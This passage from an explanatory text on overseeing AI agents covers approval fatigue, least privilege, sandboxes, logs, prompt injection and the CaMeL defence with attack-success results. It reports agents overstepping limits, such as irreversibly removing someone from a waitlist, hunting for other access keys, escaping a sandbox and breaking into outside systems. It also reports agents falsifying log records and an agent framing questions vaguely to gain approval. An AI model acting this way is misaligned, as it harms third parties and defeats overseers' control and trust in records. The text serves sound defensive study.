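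The wording of a question can matter as much as the timing. "Shall I tidy up the old files?" and "Shall I permanently delete 4,000 files, including your only copies of some photographs?" may describe the same action, but people are more likely to approve the first. An agent whose goal was to do what the user wants would have no reason to leave out the photographs, because a misinformed answer would be less useful to it. But an agent rewarded for finishing tasks or winning approval might learn to ask the vaguer question.

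Questions can also change the preferences they are supposed to measure. Someone who has never thought about burglars may want an alarm after an assistant asks how safe she feels at home. If the assistant then records that she wanted an alarm all along, it has mistaken its own influence for evidence about her. The off-switch game leaves this out because it fixes the action's value to the person before the robot moves. A robot that could change that value might find it easier to persuade people to like its planned action than to find out what they wanted.

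## How can information-seeking actions be overseen?

Even an agent that usually asks before acting needs outside checks, because it may not ask about the one action that matters. How strict those checks should be depends partly on how the agent gets its information.

| Action | What it can change | Can people undo it? | What it discloses | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stored data | Usually nothing, until the agent uses the data | They can delete copies, but a secret stays known | The contents, to the agent and whoever runs it | People and firms in the records |
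| Asking a person | The person's time, beliefs and preferences | Rarely | What the agent is doing and what it doesn't know | The person and anyone they tell |
| Searching the web | Traffic and logs on other people's computers | No, once the query has gone out | The query, to the search company | The user and anyone the query names |
| Probing a computer system | Its speed, its records or whether it works at all | Sometimes, from a backup | The sender's interest, and sometimes its login details | The system's owner and users |
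| Running a physical experiment | Materials, equipment and living things | Often not | The design, to suppliers and laboratory staff | Staff, neighbours and any participants |

Even a small probe can be irreversible. *AI Safety* describes a user who asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, and when the user objected, it couldn't put that person back.

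### Why "read-only" does not mean harmless

Many developers connect AI models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool's maker can label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside a closed system. By default, a tool with no labels is treated as destructive, unsafe to repeat, and able to reach outside a closed system. But the labels are only hints, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains, because a dishonest maker could apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files.

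A tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools, so even an accurate label is a poor guide to it. The programmer Simon Willison warns against a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, email or calendar entry that an agent will read. This is called prompt injection. If all three conditions are present, the instruction can make the agent send private data to the attacker. Web search meets two of them, since the results bring in untrusted text and the query carries information out.

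An agent can also read more than it should when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access keys. The agent only read files, but those keys might have been meant for a different task.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. For example, a calendar assistant should see only the meetings of the person it is helping. This limits the damage whether the agent misunderstands its task, obeys a hidden instruction or pursues a goal of its own.

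The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, illustrates the risk with an imaginary purchasing agent. Its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never review that access. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because a reasonable permission may not stay reasonable. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

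Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, an agent that pays invoices can pay a false one. Strict limits also suit routine work better than open-ended investigation, because nobody knows in advance which file will explain a fault. One compromise is to start an agent with little access and let it request more, but then somebody has to judge each request.

### Approvals given by habit

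A person who reviews an action in advance can catch a mistake that no rule anticipated. But users approve 97 percent of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Using both would have stopped only slightly more, 943 or 89.6 percent, because the testers caught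 just 6 commands that the check missed.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety system flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

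The automatic check makes mistakes too. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some code, but not for the destructive step the agent chose. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

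People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them more to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, but 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, a scientist may do better to review the plan for a series of experiments than to approve each one separately. Experienced users already work somewhat like this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

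### Budgets, test environments and logs

Limits on money, time and the number of requests can stop a small mistake from growing. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search will eventually run out of budget, and a speed limit can keep it from overloading a website. Limits can also improve the agent's work. In Liu and colleagues' causal problems, agents ran more controlled experiments when they could spend less on each one.

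These limits don't stop a single harmful request that is quick and uses few resources. They also have to cover all the agents together, because if each agent may send one request per second, 1,200 agents can send 1,200 per second. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026, heavy use by many agents made a shared package-installation service stop working. Another kind of limit counts rejected actions. In Claude Code, after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

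A sandbox lets an agent try things on copies instead of real systems. If it is properly isolated, it can contain even actions that nobody thought to prohibit. In the OpenAI tests, the package service had limited internet access so that it could download software, and agents exploited it to reach other destinations. In Anthropic's tests, the isolation failed because of a set-up error. Developers therefore need to test the isolation before each run, for example by checking that a connection to an outside address fails.

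A sandbox also limits what an agent can learn. A program can crash there safely, but a simulated customer may not react like a real one. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring a network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes are therefore most useful for testing how an agent behaves before it gets access to the real system.

By reviewing logs, people can find patterns across thousands of actions that they would miss when approving each action separately. But logs help only if someone reads them in time and understands them. OpenAI staff saw unauthorised messages between agents in late May 2026, according to *AI Safety*, but did not recognise the wider risk. Security monitoring led to a broader investigation only on 19 July, after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

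Logs can also be misleading. An attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. In the OpenAI tests, agents worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 percent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. *AI Safety* proposes copying an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel to a separate monitor that the agent can't write to.

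### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

Some designs separate sensing from acting inside the agent. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, while the other has the tools but never sees the text. Debenedetti et al. (2025) developed this into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

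Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
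2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The reading model receives the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its rules. It may always fetch an email, but it may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

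Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The instruction never reaches the planning model, the program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the reading model can't send anything. But the hidden text could still make the reading model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. In the original two-model design, the reminder would then go to the stranger. CaMeL's labels and rules are meant to catch this, but if the rule is to ask the user about unfamiliar addresses, the protection again depends on the user reading the question.

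Willison prefers this approach to training another model to detect attacks. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1 percent. CaMeL's guarantee comes from the program's structure, so it holds even if an attack completely fools the reading model. The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but does not ensure that the information is true.

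### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo*, which has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, and 629 security tests. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report 77 percent in their revised paper, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

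CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). For a single task, the planner may have to write a program, correct it after an error and call the reading model several times.

Later work found a gap in this protection when several agents work together. An agent treats a message from the agent above it as its user's request, so if the message includes text from an outside source, the planner will read text it was supposed to be shielded from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that, under mild assumptions, giving each agent its own CaMeL can't fully protect such a system if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner might see "send the attached text to the attached recipient"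 without seeing either attachment.

They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and made 949 attack attempts against each model and set-up. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
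| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 blocked every attack on its own, so this test can't show that CaMeL makes it safer. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced their completion rate by less than one further point. Better planners therefore seem to lose less from the separation, though the loss was still substantial.

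Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overstate how much the protection hurts performance. In these comparisons, the undefended agent can do anything, but a protected agent counts as failing if it would have needed a person's approval. In practice, many undefended agents also need approval before they do anything consequential. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals, basic tracking of untrusted data cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system.

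Their agent can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm that the list is genuine, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. This avoids nine interruptions, but a user who confirms a false list approves ten bad actions at once.

Planning in advance works less well when the agent can't predict what it will find. An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a design in which the planner writes the whole plan without seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused. Leading models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance. A misleading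 screen could also send the agent down the wrong branch, though it couldn't add a new one.

Scientific work often has the same difficulty. A planner could write the search for a threshold among 1,000 blood samples in advance, since each result leads to one of two known next steps. But it can't prepare for a result that suggests a hypothesis it never considered. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a planner that makes a bad plan on its own. In the break-ins of 2026, the agents entered other people's systems in pursuit of their tasks, so hiding hostile text from the planner would not have been enough. Rules about which systems the agents could contact might have helped.

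### Experiments on matter and on people

Laboratories already have people who decide which experiments may go ahead. For example, American institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee to oversee it. Such a committee can judge an AI's proposal by the same standards as a person's. It is harder to oversee a large number of experiments, such as GPT-5's thousands of mixtures. A committee could approve a list of ingredients and the maximum amount of each, and software could then reject any mixture outside those limits.

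Software can also check for known hazards. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that Andres Bran and colleagues described in 2024, compares a requested molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients and stops if it finds a match. Many DNA synthesis companies screen requested sequences against those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks can miss hazards that nobody has listed, such as an unexpected reaction between two ordinary chemicals. A laboratory can reduce that danger by starting with tiny quantities and using equipment that shuts down if it gets too hot.

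How closely a person must supervise the equipment depends on how independently it works. On the scale in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a person must keep a level 2 robot in sight and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, the person can do something else but must respond to a call for help within a set time. A chemical reaction could get out of control before the person responds, so the robot also needs a safe way to stop by itself.

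Experiments on people raise the question of consent. American federal rules require ethics boards to review much of the government-funded research on people, but the rules generally don't apply when a company sends its customers two versions of a message to see which one sells more. An agent could run hundreds of these comparisons without anyone outside the company reviewing them.

Ethics review doesn't always determine how a study is run. In an experiment that came to light in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments in Reddit debates, without the participants' knowledge, to see whether they could change people's minds. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

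Proposals for overseeing AI scientists mostly add checks around the system, such as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues would use to screen experiments. In *Risks of AI Scientists*, Xiangru Tang and colleagues propose training and licensing users, and auditing how they use these systems. A licence would at least identify someone responsible for an experiment, which a company's general permission to use an agent may not do.

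### Harmless steps that add up

All these checks are weaker when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, call such combinations "unsafe action chains" and note that each action may look harmless on its own.

Suppose a company lets an agent look up average salaries but not what any one person earns. The agent asks for the average in a team of eight and gets 50,000 dollars. Later, for a different report, it asks for the average among the seven who work full time and gets 48,000. The eight salaries add up to 400,000 dollars and the seven to 336,000, so the part-time employee earns 64,000. Both questions were within the agent's permissions, a manager would probably have approved either one, and two questions would not exceed any sensible limit on the number of questions.

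A system can catch some of these combinations by keeping a record of earlier events. Model Context Protocol suggests that once a session has taken in untrusted content, the software running the agent could tighten approvals for the rest of it. CaMeL's labels have a similar purpose, since an address that came from an email stays untrusted however many steps later the agent uses it. In the salary example, the database could refuse any question whose answer, together with earlier ones, would reveal an individual's pay. It would need to record other agents' questions too, because two agents could each ask one of the questions and put both answers in the same report.
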